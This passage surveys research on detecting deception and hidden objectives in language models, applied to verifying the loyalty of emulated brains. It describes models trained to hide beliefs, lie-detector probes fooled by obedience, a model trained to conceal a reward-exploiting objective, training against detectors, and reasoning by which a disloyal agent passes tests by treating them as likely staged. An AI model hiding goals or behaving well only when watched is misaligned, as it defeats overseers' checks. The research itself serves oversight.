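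They trained some of their own models to believe that the user is female, or male, and to deny knowing it. To check that the belief was real, they gave the models tasks that depended on the user's gender without mentioning it. One model used the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. In these tests, the models showed the expected belief in 60 per cent of cases in one version and 78 per cent in a later one.

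This check is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can use a model as a test case only if they have already shown what it believes, so the test excludes the hardest cases, in which nothing gives the belief away. Similarly, an operator evaluating a loyalty decoder could include only the disloyal emulations he had already caught by other means, and he would not know the decoder's sensitivity to the rest.

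A detector that finds falsehoods can still miss deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open language models and found that some reliably misled people without saying anything false.

### Truth confused with obedience

The same model can write as a climate scientist or as a flat-earther, which raises the question of what it believes itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. The study collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half in the role of characters such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist.

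On one of the models, most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well, with areas under the curve between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same instruction, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for one probe and from 0.90 to 0.33 for another, so both ranked the false answer as more truthful more than half the time.

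The researchers suspected that the probes were responding to obedience. They tested this by asking questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and telling the model to answer in square brackets. The model could answer "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but obeys it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.40, and most scored below 0.20, so they nearly always preferred the obedient falsehood. The exception had done badly when the models answered in character. In the probes' training data, a model that told the truth was usually also doing what it ought to do, and the data did not separate the two.

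Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on the role-play answers, and 0.976 when both answers followed the same instruction. It also scored perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other confounds, but they had designed its training to remove those three confounds, and they expect that others remain. On a different model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.17 on the role-play answers that shared an instruction.

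This is the same kind of problem that Lee and colleagues found with selfishness in fMRI studies of deception, and perfect recordings did not prevent it. It would be especially troublesome after a loyalty edit. If a sincerity decoder actually tracked obedience, an emulation that an operator had edited to obey him would look sincere whenever she said what he told her to say.

Developers can deliberately teach a system to defeat a detector by training it against that detector, as they did with one model in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026).

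### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras, the footage would look normal, but the system's predictions might depend on internal knowledge that the diamond was gone. The problem is to train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about it honestly.

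People would train the reporter on cases in which they can check whether the diamond is there. One possible reporter translates what the system knows. Another reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the right answer in every case that people can check, so the training rewards them equally. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when an honest report matters.

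Here the edited woman's loyalty corresponds to the diamond, and the operator's observations of her correspond to the cameras. A decoder trained on cases he could check might learn to report what she values, or what he would conclude from watching her. Testing it on more cases of the same kind would not help, even if he ran thousands of copies. To tell which it had learned, he would need cases in which he had been fooled and later discovered the truth in another way, such as through a confession or evidence of a plot.

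He could also look for reasons to expect one decoder rather than the other. If the direct translation needs fewer weights than a simulation of his own judgement, a fitting procedure that favours small decoders may find it first. But a simple decoder may not be the honest one, since a decoder that answers "does she obey?" may be even simpler.

### Finding a planted objective

An auditor who can't trust a single probe can combine several kinds of evidence. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that developers use to score models' answers. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that such a system rated recipes with chocolate more highly. It would not admit to the objective when asked. Marks and colleagues also checked that the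 model exploited scoring errors that they had left out of the training meant to produce this behaviour. Cooney and colleagues regard this as some of the best evidence that an altered model really has the objective it hides.

Four teams then tried to find out what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams looked for clues in the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data.

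The result shows that auditors with enough access can find a concealed objective, and that conversation alone may not be enough. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the data they could search included the documents that had produced the objective. An operator who had edited an emulation would have a record of the edit, but no comparable record of the years that shaped the emulated person's earlier values, and no description of any side effects of the edit.

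Another approach looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each internal activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can use it to list the concepts the model is ready to express at a given moment, even if it never mentions them. Because the meanings come from the model's own words, researchers don't have to label statements as true or false.

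The paper's name refers to a theory that a small part of the human brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest proceeds automatically. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in language models. Anthropic reports that once the concept "France" is active in this part of its model Claude, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked that part, Claude still spoke fluently but lost its more complex abilities. Deception that needs several steps of silent planning may have to use representations that the lens can read.

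A similar lens for an emulated brain would show the thoughts she could report, which would help if she were hiding one. It would help less with a value that guides her but that she cannot describe, like the honesty of the official who thinks of himself as a cynic. Like a thought decoder, it would also not show whether she endorsed a concept she had in mind.

### How brains differ from language models

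Language models are the best available test of complete access, but they differ from brains in ways that affect how well the results apply to an emulated brain.

In a typical language model, information moves through a fixed series of layers for each token, so researchers can apply a probe at a definite point. Brains are recurrent, meaning that signals return to the neurons they came from, often many times before a person acts. A brain has no equivalent of the last token of a statement, so an operator would have to decide when during an emulated person's thinking to take a reading. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart might differ because the person was still making up their mind.

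The connections between neurons also change with experience, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A decoder of an emulated person could therefore go out of date even if no one edited the emulation. The operator could freeze the connections, but the person would then be unable to form lasting memories, and the operator would be testing someone with a severe impairment.

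Brain chemistry also complicates decoding. Jonas and Kording mention the diversity of proteins at each synapse and the chemical messengers that diffuse beyond the synapses where neurons release them. The same wiring can behave differently when the level of a chemical changes, as it does with hunger or stress. A decoder trained on recordings from one chemical state might misread recordings from another, and the operator would need a model of the chemistry even to know which state the emulated brain was in.

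Some differences would make an emulation easier to read than a language model. Levinstein and Herrmann note that evidence about a language model's beliefs is mostly limited to the text it produces, whereas people also act on their beliefs, for example by investing their own money. An emulated person would have a life history, including her conduct before the emulation, and relatives who knew her. She would also usually have one set of beliefs, rather than a different set for each character she could play, so it would be clearer what counted as lying.

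Researchers can make and study hundreds of deliberately deceptive language models, whose planted goals they know. But to build comparable training data from emulations, they would have to make emulated people disloyal or deceitful on purpose and examine what had changed inside them. Anyone who thought emulations could suffer would object strongly, so an operator might have far fewer examples to learn from than the researchers whose probes failed.

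### Shulman's proposal to test copies

An operator could rely less on interpretation by testing the emulation's behaviour on a huge scale. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. The operator could subject copies to exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software to get a clear picture of those loyalties. If he approved the saved state, he could make any number of copies from it for positions of trust.

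Restoring an emulated brain to a saved state before each test avoids several problems that arise with living people. The restored copy doesn't remember earlier tests, so she can't learn from them how to pass the next one. The operator can try a bribe, then restore the saved state and try a threat, without the bribe affecting her response to the threat.

Running an emulated brain many times is informative only if the runs differ, because replaying the same situation with the same inputs and random numbers gives the same result every time. Even an operator with the computing power to run millions of different situations would not know which ones matter, and he could not convincingly stage events such as the collapse of the government that employs him.

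She may also realise that she is being tested. Suppose that staged situations outnumber real ones by 1,000 to one and look the same to her. If she knows this and is disloyal, she should think there is about one chance in 1,000 that the present situation is real. Betrayal during a test would gain her nothing and expose her, so she should betray the operator only if the benefit of success would be more than about 1,000 times the harm of exposure. She would pass nearly every test while remaining disloyal. The constant possibility of a test might keep her honest in ordinary work, which may be all that some operators want, but it would make her behaviour poor evidence of her values. Cooney and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI systems, which might lie in easily detected ways during an evaluation and save subtler methods for later.

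Approval also applies only to the state that the operator tested. Shulman acknowledges that copies might change their values as their experiences diverge, and suggests that groups of copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the saved state. This would limit how far any copy could drift, but it depends on the copies remaining willing to be deleted, which would also need testing. Even a new copy might change her mind within minutes if she learned something alarming.

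Copying also makes a mistaken loyalty test much more serious. Shulman describes saved states that someone could copy billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. When a test wrongly clears one disloyal human recruit, the others may still be loyal, but every copy of a disloyal saved state has the same hidden disposition, and the same unforeseen event could turn them all against the operator at once.
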